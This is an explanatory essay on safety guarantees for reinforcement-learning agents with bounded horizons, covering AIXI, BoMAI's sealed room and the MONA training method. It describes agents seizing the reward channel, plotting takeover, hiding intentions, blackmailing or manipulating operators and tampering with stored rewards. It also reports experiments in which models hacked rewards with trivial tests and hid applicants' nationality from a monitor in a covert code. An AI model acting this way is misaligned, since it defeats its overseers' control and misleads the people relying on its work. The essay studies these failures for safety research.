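# Model classes for provably safe reinforcement learning agents with bounded horizons

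## Agents, world-models and horizons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns which actions bring it reward, a number that the designers give for outcomes they want. The method is attractive because one algorithm could in principle learn any task that someone can score. But an agent that is good enough at collecting reward may collect it in ways nobody intended, and some of those ways do irreversible damage.

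In a small body of theoretical work, researchers design agents on paper and prove theorems about them. The theorems usually show that if the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers, the agent avoids a certain kind of harm or does at least as well as a human it can consult. Almost none of these agents could run on a real computer, but the proofs are useful because they show which assumptions keep the agent safe, and an engineer can then ask whether a practical system meets them. The guarantees depend heavily on how many future steps the agent considers when maximising reward, and on which hypotheses about the world it considers.

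### The formal setting

At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the world returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents in very general environments, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

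The history, h, is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy, π, gives the probability of each next action after any history. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, so the policy can ignore earlier history. Work on general environments drops that assumption, along with the assumption that every mistake is reversible. The world may contain traps, which are states from which the agent can never recover the lost reward.

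A world-model, ν, is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the chosen action. The set of world-models that an agent considers possible is its model class, M, which some papers call the hypothesis space. Before seeing any data the agent gives each world-model a positive weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. These weights are the prior. The weights after seeing a history h are the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives them:

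w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / [ sum over every ρ in M of w(ρ) · ρ(h) ]

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in h, taking the actions in h as fixed. It is the product of the probabilities that ν gave to the observation and reward at each step. The agent's policy does not appear in the formula, because the probability that the agent would choose those actions is the same under every world-model and cancels. A world-model therefore gains weight when it gave the data a higher probability than the other world-models did.

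The Bayes mixture, ξ, averages the predictions of all the world-models, weighting each by its posterior probability. It is the agent's overall forecast of what will follow an action.

Most of the theorems also need an assumption about the true environment, μ, which is the rule that generates the observations and rewards. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, assume that μ is in the model class M with positive prior weight. They call this prior support, and other authors call it realizability. The assumption is needed because the update rule never raises a world-model's weight from zero. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) says that Bayesian agents in general typically function well only when the true environment is in their class. But nobody knows μ, so a designer who wants prior support has to make M enormous. Cohen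 and colleagues accept that their own agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), must simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives to it.

### Value and horizon

The value of a policy is the expected reward an agent collects by following it from now on. The horizon is how far into the future that reward is counted, and there are two common ways to set it.

BoMAI works in episodes. An episode is a block of m steps whose rewards the agent maximises on their own, and at step t of an episode the value of policy π in world-model ν is

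V(π, ν, h) = expected value of r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(m), given h

where r(t) is the reward at step t. Rewards after step m do not enter the sum at all. The world, however, need not reset when the episode ends, and whatever the agent did to it carries over.

The alternative is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward a little more the later it comes:

V(π, ν, h) = expected value of (1 − γ) · [ r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … ], given h

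The factor 1 − γ only keeps the value between 0 and 1. A discounted objective has no fixed cutoff, so theorists use an effective horizon, the number of steps that hold all but a small fraction of the total weight. If that fraction is 1%, the effective horizon is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 459 steps for γ = 0.99, so a small increase in γ can lengthen it about tenfold.

An agent that does not know the true environment can average over its world-models, weighting each by its posterior probability. A policy's value in the resulting Bayes mixture equals the weighted average of its values in the separate world-models, and a policy that maximises this average is Bayes-optimal. This optimality is relative to the agent's beliefs, so if they are wrong, a Bayes-optimal policy can do badly in the true environment and keep doing badly.

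### The button

Suppose an agent has two actions, waiting and pressing a button, and two world-models, A and B. Waiting gives a reward of 0.5 per step in both. Pressing gives a reward of 0 for five steps, including the step of the press, and then 1 per step forever in A and 0 forever in B. A press is irreversible. The prior is 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B.

Suppose the agent waits. Both world-models gave probability 1 to a reward of 0.5, so the posterior weight on A is

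0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9

which is where it started. A second wait multiplies the same numbers by 1 again, and so does the millionth. The agent can learn about the button only if A and B disagree about something it observes, and they disagree about nothing until the button is down. Pressing is no quick test either. The first five rewards are 0 in both world-models, so the posterior stays at 0.9 until the sixth step, when a reward of 1 proves A and a reward of 0 proves B. In B the proof arrives inside a trap.

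A small change would make waiting informative. Suppose a light came on during a wait with probability 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. Seeing the light once would raise the weight on A to 0.72 / 0.76, about 0.95. Over many waits the agent would learn whether it was in A or B without touching the button, but designers cannot count on having such a signal.

In an episode of m steps, waiting throughout earns 0.5m. Pressing at the first step earns m − 5 in A and nothing in B, so its value in the mixture is 0.9(m − 5) for m ≥ 5. Pressing is better when 0.9(m − 5) > 0.5m, or m > 11.25. The agent therefore waits in episodes of up to 11 steps and presses in longer ones.

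| Episode length m | Value of waiting | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 85.5 |

Delaying the press never helps, since each step of delay gains 0.5 and gives up 0.9, so the agent presses at once or not at all. If B is true, pressing loses the agent 6 units of reward in this 12-step episode and 6 more in every later episode, without end, but only the first 6 count in its decision. The short horizon makes the agent cautious for m = 11, but it does so by leaving most of the possible gains and losses out of the decision.

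An agent's behaviour also depends on how it combines world-models. When BoMAI is maximising reward, it plans inside a single most probable world-model instead of averaging. In the button problem that model is A, where pressing is worth m − 5, and the agent presses from m = 11 on, one step earlier than the averaging agent. The gap is much larger when the prior on A is 0.51. An averaging agent then does not press until m = 256, while an agent that plans inside A alone still presses from m = 11.

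The example also shows the limit of what a Bayesian agent learns. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under prior support, the agent's value estimate for the policy it follows converges to the true value. This is on-policy accuracy, which means that the agent learns to predict what follows the actions it takes, but not necessarily what would follow other actions. If B is true, an agent that waits forever predicts every reward perfectly but remains 90% confident in A.

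### AIXI and the incentive to seize reward

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent whose model class contains every computable environment. Its prior favours simplicity by giving each world-model a weight proportional to 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it, so each additional bit halves the weight. If the world is computable, prior support holds automatically. Because AIXI weighs future reward, it may also explore to gain information, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, defend it as a mathematical model of advanced AI, arguing that large neural networks show a similar bias towards simple explanations. Some evidence supports this analogy, but theorems about AIXI do not automatically apply to neural networks.

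The formalism treats reward as arriving from outside. In practice, reward passes through a physical channel, perhaps a person typing a score on a keyboard, and that channel is part of the world the agent acts on. Cohen and colleagues note that one of AIXI's world-models is that reward depends on which key gets pressed on a certain computer. This world-model is true, so it predicts the rewards correctly and probably comes to dominate the posterior. If some policy would then let AIXI take control of the keyboard, and of anyone who might interfere, AIXI finds that policy and carries it out.

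Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the agent cannot determine from its data what the reward was for. When designers give a large reward to signal that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

Researchers often call interference with the reward channel wireheading. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes it from the broader category of reward hacking. In an ordinary reward hack, the measurement works as designed but measures the wrong thing, so a better reward specification would fix it. A wireheading agent corrupts the measurement itself, and no specification helps if the agent controls how the reward is measured. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in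 Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a variant in systems that learn their reward function from human feedback, where the agent changes the function by influencing the feedback.

The argument about power is meant to apply even to careful designers, who could not close every loophole in a protocol if the agent could overpower the people running it. This would be true even if published cases of reward hacking mostly show careless design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) further argues that an agent that maximises reward until the end of time has to make sure that humans never switch it off or undo its reward tampering. It therefore has reason to hide its intentions until it has a workable plan. The prospect of future tampering is enough to create a motive for self-preservation and deception.

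This argument does not apply to every system trained with rewards. It requires an agent that chooses its actions by expected reward, a takeover with decent odds of success, and a horizon long enough for the later reward to outweigh the reward lost during the attempt. In the button example, the agent likewise receives no reward for some steps, then the maximum forever if the plan works and nothing if it fails. With a horizon of m = 11, the agent leaves the button alone. Bounded horizons attract people who want proofs because a designer can choose m, even though they may be unable to judge how likely a takeover is to succeed.

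### Three kinds of guarantee

Papers in this field use the word "guarantee" for results of very different strength, so a reader judging a claim should find out early which kind of guarantee the paper provides.

A limit guarantee describes an agent's behavior as time goes to infinity. Cohen and colleagues prove one about BoMAI and its mentor, a person who chooses the actions when the agent asks. With probability 1, as the number of episodes grows, BoMAI's expected reward per episode becomes at least as high as the mentor's, up to a gap that shrinks to zero. The theorem gives no bound on how many episodes this takes. A limit guarantee can also hold because the agent is trapped in a bad state. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines a policy as strongly asymptotically optimal if its value converges to the best achievable value in every environment of the class, and weakly so if only the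 averages converge. Under both definitions, an agent that enters an inescapable "hell", for example by pressing the button in B, counts as optimal because no policy could do better from there.

A guarantee with a rate bounds the regret (the reward lost compared with a reference policy) after a given number of steps. The agent that Ebtekar and Cohen design usually maximises expected reward but sometimes lets one of several mentors act. Its regret against the best mentor after T steps is of order T^(2/3+ε), for any small positive ε. Ignoring constants and the ε, a million steps include on the order of 10,000 (1%) in which the agent falls noticeably short of the mentor, and a billion steps include a million (0.1%). But the constants can be large, because the bound grows with ln(1/w(μ)), where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The logarithm is about 0.1 when that weight is 0.9,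 and 693 when it is 2^(−1,000). Low regret also does not rule out a single disaster, because Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's own history. An agent that has pressed the button in B incurs no further regret, because a mentor in its position would also earn nothing.

The third kind concerns a named event and comes closest to what most people mean by safety. Ebtekar and Cohen consider any event that a program can recognise from the history, such as a press of the button. They build an agent whose world-models allow rewards as low as −L, although real rewards never fall below 0. If L is at least 2 to the power K + C, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a fixed constant, the agent never triggers the event before a mentor does. This holds from the first step, and the proof relies on the breadth of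 the model class, which need not contain the true environment. The required L can be very large. If K + C is 20, L must exceed a million, and each further bit doubles it. Ebtekar and Cohen give no value for C. The agent also forgoes reward in A, where pressing the button would have doubled its income, because it does not press until a mentor has.

### The order of the design choices

When designing such an agent, it is best to choose the objective's horizon first, because later definitions refer to it. In BoMAI, for example, whether a world-model counts as harmless depends on what the actions of the current episode can affect, so the episode has to be defined first. The model class and its prior come next. The class has to be large enough to contain the true world-model, and the prior determines which world-model ranks highest when several fit the data equally well, as A and B do for an agent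 that waits.

The data an agent can gather safely may never be enough to tell its world-models apart, and an agent that tries every action itself will eventually take one that destroys it. The designer therefore has to decide when the agent should ask a mentor. The next decision is whether the agent, while several world-models remain plausible, should average over them, plan with the most likely one, or plan for the worst. The designer decides last what the agent should do when none of its world-models is true, because most of the theorems no longer apply in that case.

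## Limiting how far ahead the agent's objective reaches

A designer can shorten the agent's horizon by counting reward only until the episode ends, by discounting later rewards, or by having the agent optimise a single step while a person judges where that step will lead. These methods remove different motives, and a proof about one does not apply to the others.

### Deadlines, discounts and approval

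An episodic objective has a fixed deadline, so the agent looks fewer steps ahead as the deadline approaches. At step 3 of a 12-step episode it counts ten rewards, and at step 12 it counts one.

A discounted objective gives some weight to every future reward, however distant. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and could, without giving up any reward, prepare a takeover that would raise its reward to 1 after 1,000 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the takeover adds 0.5 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.00002, to a normalised value of 0.5. An agent that maximises value acts on even this small a difference, so discounting deters a distant plan only if preparing it means giving up some reward. In a 100-step episode, the takeover adds exactly 0 because the higher reward would come after the episode ends.

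Optimising a single step is the same as setting γ to 0, and it leaves the agent with no foresight of its own. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), an overseer supplies the foresight by scoring how useful each action is likely to be later.

A designer might also try a sliding window, in which the agent always counts the next M rewards. Rewards beyond the current window can still influence the agent's current choice, because the return inside that window depends on what the agent will do at the next step, when its window will extend one step further. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be milder than that of ordinary long-horizon training, but they call it hard to predict. A fixed deadline avoids the problem because the agent plans towards the same endpoint at every step in the episode.

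### Two meanings of "episode"

In BoMAI, the agent's goal extends only to the end of the episode, but the world continues. The state of the room at the start of the next episode can depend on what happened outside it between episodes. In much of the work on regret bounds, the world resets after each episode, so the next one starts from the same state, or the same distribution over states, regardless of what the agent did before.

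A reset between episodes limits the loss from a mistake to one episode. The button from the previous section pays off only after five steps, and only in world-model A. With 12-step episodes, the averaging agent presses it and, if B is true, loses 6 units of reward in that episode. If the world resets, the agent has learned by the sixth step that B is true, so it waits in every later episode and its total loss stays at 6. A regret bound that assumes resets does not cover the case where the world does not reset. In that case, the button stays down and the loss recurs in every episode, reaching 6,000 units over a thousand episodes.

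BoMAI's safety argument requires only that the agent's objective end with each episode, not that the environment reset. Nobody can reset the outside world after an agent has acted on it, so an argument that relied on resets would apply only to simulations and a few controlled settings.

### BoMAI's sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, place BoMAI's computer in a room with one door. The computer has no connection to the outside and runs a formally verified operating system, meaning one mathematically proven to behave as specified. An operator, who is not the mentor, sits in the room. At each step, BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward.

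The human operator gives the reward for tasks that nobody knows how to score automatically, such as proposing a promising research agenda. For simple tasks, a program could do this instead. Cohen and colleagues say that having a human in the loop is not a safety measure.

The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but the episode ends before the door opens. For every remaining step, BoMAI receives a reward of 0 and an empty observation. If an episode has m = 20 steps, BoMAI has been earning 0.8 per step, and the operator opens the door after step 8, BoMAI forfeits 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 units of reward. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again. A time limit prevents any episode from lasting forever.

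If BoMAI could still earn reward after the door opened, it might gain by getting the operator to leave and change something outside that affected the remaining rewards. Because those rewards are set to zero, it has a reason to keep the operator in the room instead. It may well try to influence the operator, but only for what that influence can do before the episode ends.

Cohen and colleagues draw the set-up as a causal influence diagram, a graph in which an arrow runs from each quantity to the ones it directly affects. Actions affect the state of the room, and the room affects the next observation and reward. The room and the outside world affect each other only between episodes. An action in episode i can therefore affect reward along two routes:

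action → room → reward in episode i

action → room → outside world → room → reward in episode i + 1

An agent has an incentive to control something only if it lies on a path from the agent's action to a reward the agent is trying to maximise. The room lies on such a path, but the outside world lies only on the path to later rewards, which the agent is not trying to maximise in episode i.

### Why outside power is useless to the agent

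The informal argument for BoMAI's safety has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward of the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and leaving ends the episode.
3. By then, BoMAI has received all the reward it will get for that episode.
4. No effect on the outside world can therefore raise the reward that BoMAI is maximising.

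This argument applies even if BoMAI is capable and knowledgeable. An advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists even though it never observes it directly, and it might know exactly how to take over that world and still have no reason to do so.

The argument assumes that nothing gets out of the room. That assumption has looked weaker since July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR reported this in August 2026.

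The four steps describe the actual set-up, but BoMAI plans using a world-model that it has to learn. It could wrongly believe that outside events can still change its reward, for instance because someone might later alter the number in the computer's memory. BoMAI's prior has to make such beliefs unlikely. Cohen and colleagues warn that a causal diagram with nice properties does not guarantee that an agent in that situation behaves well.

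Only an informal argument covers the period before BoMAI's beliefs are accurate. BoMAI should learn quickly that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Its designers could also teach it this repeatedly during the episodes in which the mentor chooses the actions. This is plausible, but the theorems do not establish that BoMAI will learn the two things in that order, which is an empirical question.

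### Damage that comes later

BoMAI can cause harm even if all four steps hold. For example, the agent may know that pressing a quick button gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the current episode and 0 in every later one, while waiting gives 0.5 per step as before. In an 11-step episode, pressing at the first step earns 11 and waiting earns 5.5, so an episodic agent presses. It gains 5.5 in this episode and ignores the 5.5 it will lose in each later one. Over a thousand episodes, its total reward is 5,489 lower than if it had waited.

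The same 11-step agent does not press the slow button. If the quick button gives reward for 11 steps and then nothing, a discounted agent's behaviour depends on γ. The slow button is worth 0.9γ^5 in the mixture, the quick button is worth 1 − γ^11, and waiting is worth 0.5.

| Objective | Waiting | Slow button | Quick button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11-step episode | 5.5 | 5.4 (waits) | 11 (presses) |
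| γ = 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.475 (waits) | 0.755 (presses) |
| γ = 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.531 (presses) | 0.686 (presses) |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.856 (presses) | 0.105 (waits) |

The agent leaves the slow button alone only if γ is below about 0.889, and leaves the quick button alone only if γ is above about 0.939. No value of γ meets both conditions, so tuning the horizon alone cannot make the agent careful in general. A short horizon removes the agent's motive to work toward delayed rewards, including by acquiring power, but it also removes the motive to avoid delayed losses.

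Even in the sealed room, BoMAI could earn its reward with text that causes harm later. Suppose the operator asks for the design of a new drug and rewards the most impressive proposal. If that proposal would poison patients a year later and the operator cannot tell, BoMAI will print it, because its objective gives it no incentive either to harm the patients or to spare them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the general point that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally.

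Cohen and colleagues recognise part of this problem. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and these will be correct only insofar as the operator can tell the difference. They do not regard this as dangerous, because people can keep adjusting an agent that has no goals in the outside world until it works. For example, operators could use the next episode to ask for the best argument that the last proposal will fail. The short horizon makes BoMAI a more useful critic of its own proposal, because the reward for that proposal is in the past and BoMAI has nothing to gain from defending it. But this works only if the operators find the flaw before anyone acts on the proposal.

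Two variants of BoMAI aim at true answers more directly. In one, Cohen and colleagues put two agents in the room to debate a yes-or-no question, and the operator rewards the agent whose side he finds more convincing. Both agents lose if the door opens before the debate ends. Outside a sealed room, either agent would have an incentive to seize power and settle the debate in its favour. The other variant has no reward. BoMAI describes a hypothetical event, the operator estimates its probability, and BoMAI tries to make that forecast as accurate as possible. If the event happens, a forecast of 90% scores ln 0.9, about −0.11, and one of 60% scores −0.51. This variant also needs the room, because an unconfined agent could improve its score by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

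### The blackmail objection

Cohen and colleagues take the blackmail objection more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. Since its objective gives no weight to the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat after receiving the reward.

They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. The operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing there, so BoMAI could hardly make it credible. They add that a threat of global catastrophe is probably not the most credible one available to BoMAI.

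This reply is strongest when the operator knows that he has received a threat. He can then throw away everything BoMAI printed in that episode, though he loses the work it contained. He could even give in, and the direct result would be that BoMAI receives a reward it did not deserve. The reply is weaker when the operator unknowingly becomes BoMAI's instrument, a possibility that Cohen and colleagues mention. An operator who does not know which of his actions will cause the damage can avoid it only by doing nothing, which nobody can keep up for long. The four-step argument helps a little here, since BoMAI would gain nothing from causing the damage after the episode. But it might gain from convincing the operator that the damage is already on its way.

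### Training that brings long-term incentives back

Everything so far assumes that the agent is short-sighted. BoMAI is short-sighted by definition, because its algorithm computes the best plan for one episode. But engineers usually train agents instead of defining their behaviour exactly, and training can bring back incentives that the objective leaves out.

Krueger and colleagues study systems that can improve their performance by changing the data they will later receive. A news recommender, for instance, can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. An environment may contain an incentive that the learning algorithm does not respond to. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and a small change to the algorithm can reveal it.

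Their test for short-sightedness is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. The reward depends on the agent's current action and the one before it:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore defect every time, even though always cooperating would earn 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5. An agent that cooperates fails this test, because it is giving up immediate reward for later reward that its objective ignores.

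A simple learning algorithm with γ = 0 passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, after each interval, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Although each learner still had γ = 0 and the rewards were the same, the agents often cooperated when populations were large and intervals were short.

A learner that cooperates with probability p at every step has an expected reward of p − p/2 − 1/2, which is −0.05 for p = 0.9 and −0.45 for p = 0.1. Training pushes each learner towards defection, because defecting gives more reward at any given moment, but selection between learners favours those that have just cooperated and are now receiving the benefit. The failure appeared even when selection happened after every step, so it does not require an outer process with a longer horizon than the learner's.

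An outer process is not necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with γ = 0 and no population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. If the previous action were cooperation as often as defection, the algorithm would estimate a value of 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so it would defect. But an agent tends to repeat itself, so most of its data on defecting come from steps after a defection, where the reward is −0.5, and most of its data on cooperating come from steps after cooperation, where the reward is 0. Its estimate for cooperating can then be at least as high as its estimate for defecting.

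The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment so that the benefit of each learner's investment goes to another learner. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple algorithm, though it still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and selection after every step. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had raised accuracy faster but also shifted users' interests further.

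These are toy environments, and they do not contradict any theorem about BoMAI, but they matter to anyone who builds an approximation of it. If a developer runs twenty episodic agents and keeps the ones with the highest reward over a hundred episodes, the developer is selecting for success across episodes. An agent that sacrifices reward in one episode to gain more in the next may be among those kept. A claimed guarantee about a short horizon therefore has to cover the whole training process, including choices people make between runs.

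### One-step optimisation with an overseer's approval

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is a training method for ordinary neural networks, and it was designed to prevent reward hacking over several steps, in which an agent earns a high return through a combination of actions that would not have earned it separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise

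r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

and MONA chooses it to maximise

r(i) + approval(i)

where approval(i) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must not base this estimate on what actually happened after the action. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that looked useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the state that the action produces, the immediate reward and the approval, but no later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control later states and rewards too. The proof uses the same criterion as BoMAI's diagram. Later rewards do not appear in MONA's objective, so no route can lead to them. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about what an action will lead to.

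Approval can also help with the quick button, which a purely short-sighted agent presses because pressing gives an immediate reward of 1 and waiting gives only 0.5. The agent waits if the overseer knows that the button destroys later income and scores pressing more than 0.5 below waiting. MONA can therefore deal with later harm only as far as the overseer can foresee it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards but differed in whether later rewards could influence earlier actions.

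In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps, first writing ten test cases and then writing code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The code earned reward for the fraction of these tests it passed, and the test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

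Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get full marks for correctness, and the model's code would pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring small penalties, the total reward is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, either kind earns 0.1 when the model writes it, so the model has no incentive to make the tests easy. Experiments with ten runs of each method matched this. Ordinary training produced trivial tests, high measured reward and code that did badly on separate high-quality tests. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the separate tests.

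In the second environment, the model first rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected each application based only on the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did, so secretly passing on nationality in the rewritten text would raise the reward.

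Over five runs of each method, ordinary training reached scores that should be impossible without knowing the nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ordinary model encoded nationality in its tone. It favourably described the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, but described an English teacher with identical figures as having very little disposable income left. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's did not change and stayed at about the best score possible without knowing the nationality.

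The researchers also accidentally ran one experiment with the monitor's reward reversed, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still hid it. They suggest the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training, so this environment is better evidence that long-horizon training can produce a hidden code than that the monitor caused it.

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. If delivering one box takes 10 steps and the trick takes 30, the returns are 0.9 and 1.7. The MONA agent did not use the trick, but agents with longer horizons did. When the researchers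 added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon length gave good performance without the trick.

MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. In one test, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model decide each rewritten loan application and based the approval score on the result. The agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy, and the reward hacking came back. If an overseer simulates the future accurately enough, with the agent itself acting in the simulation, this recreates most of ordinary reinforcement learning.

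### What the short horizon costs

MONA can perform very well if the overseer has good foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an optimal policy would collect after the action, the MONA agent is itself optimal. If approval equals the future reward some expert would collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. This is because at each step the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and the expert's action is always one of the options.

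An agent trained with MONA does not learn strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo baffled top players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, but the move later turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it at the time. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider the risks small enough to handle by monitoring. They also note that developers train AI systems with longer horizons as the systems become more capable.

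The method also has limits that better approval would not remove. A single action can be a reward hack, as when the model writes code that recognises each test case and prints the expected answer. The agent may also take the first step of a longer hack because that step happens to look good by itself. Lengthening the horizon can make behaviour worse as well as better. In an example that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent looking one step ahead collects the maximum total reward of 91, while an agent looking two steps ahead collects −91. A designer therefore cannot infer from an agent's good behaviour at one horizon how it will behave at a slightly longer or shorter one.

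A short horizon also changes what an agent needs to know. *General agents need world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can reliably reach goals many steps away must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer could recover this model from the agent's choices. An agent that optimises only the immediate outcome can do so perfectly without such a model, so the result does not extend to it. BoMAI is built with explicit world-models, so its designer can at least ask which of them it will come to use. Someone who trains a one-step agent may find no world-model to examine, and would then have to judge the agent by its behaviour and the approval it received.

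## A model class that favours harmless world-models

The argument that BoMAI has no use for outside power works only if the world-model it picks at the start of each episode implies that outside events cannot change that episode's reward. Data alone may never ensure that BoMAI picks such a model, because the computer stores the rewards in its memory, where something could change them after the door opens.

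### Given rewards and stored rewards

Cohen and colleagues point out that an advanced agent might consider tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that alters a memory cell on BoMAI's computer. How worthwhile this looks to the agent depends on whether it takes its reward to be the number the operator types (a given-reward model) or the number the memory ends up holding (a stored-reward model).

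Suppose the operator gives a single reward, at the last step of the episode, and ordinary work earns 0.6. BoMAI could instead spend the episode persuading the operator to do something outside the room that would later overwrite the stored reward with a 1. The operator would enter only 0.4 for such an episode, and the plan would work half the time. In the stored-reward model, persuasion has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

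| World-model | Ordinary work | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Given reward | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Stored reward | 0.6 | 0.7 |

An agent that plans with the given-reward model does the work, while one that plans with the stored-reward model tries persuasion. The second agent would try persuasion whenever the chance of success was above one third.

As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the typed number and the stored number always match. As with the button, no amount of such data can favour one world-model over the other, so the agent would have to try tampering to find out which is true.

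Other world-models have the same structure. In 2019 Michael Cohen described an early version of BoMAI in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum. One commenter suggested that the agent might print something in episode 117 that led people to run it many more times, with episode 117 ending in a high reward in most of those runs. If the agent thinks it could be in any of the runs, this plan raises its expected reward. Cohen replied that the plan requires the operator to leave the room, so it belongs with the stored-reward model. He added that the data would rule out such a world-model if two runs ever received different observations or rewards.

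A designer cannot simply delete these world-models from the class and must rely on the prior instead, because the class is enormous and its members are programs that need not represent the world in a way a person would recognise.

### A short tape for the episode

BoMAI's model class is designed so that a world-model needs extra memory if its rewards depend on what happens outside, and BoMAI's prior gives less weight to world-models that need more memory.

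Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a fixed table of rules. One tape lists the agent's actions. Another holds random bits, which allow the machine's predictions to be probabilistic. The machine writes observations and rewards on an output tape and does its calculations on two work tapes. One work tape has only ℓ cells, and the other has no limit. What the machine can do depends on whether an episode is running:

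| | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's actions | yes | no |
| Write observations and rewards | yes | no |
| Work on the ℓ-cell tape | yes | yes |
| Move along the unlimited tape | no | yes |

A simulation of one episode goes as follows:

1. Before the episode, the machine works out the state of the room and writes it on the ℓ-cell tape.
2. It reads the first action, which starts the episode and freezes its position on the unlimited tape.
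3. It calculates what happens in the room, using only the ℓ cells, and writes some bits on the output tape. The bits it writes before reading the next action encode one observation and one reward.
4. After the last of the m actions, it can use the unlimited tape again. It now works out what the operator did outside, how the world changed, and what the room will be like next time.

A world-model assigns to a series of observations and rewards the probability that its machine prints that series when the random bits are fair coin flips. If the machine gets stuck and never reads another action, its output counts as an empty observation and a reward of 0 from then on. The operator cannot type an empty observation, so a machine that gets stuck during an ordinary episode is soon refuted.

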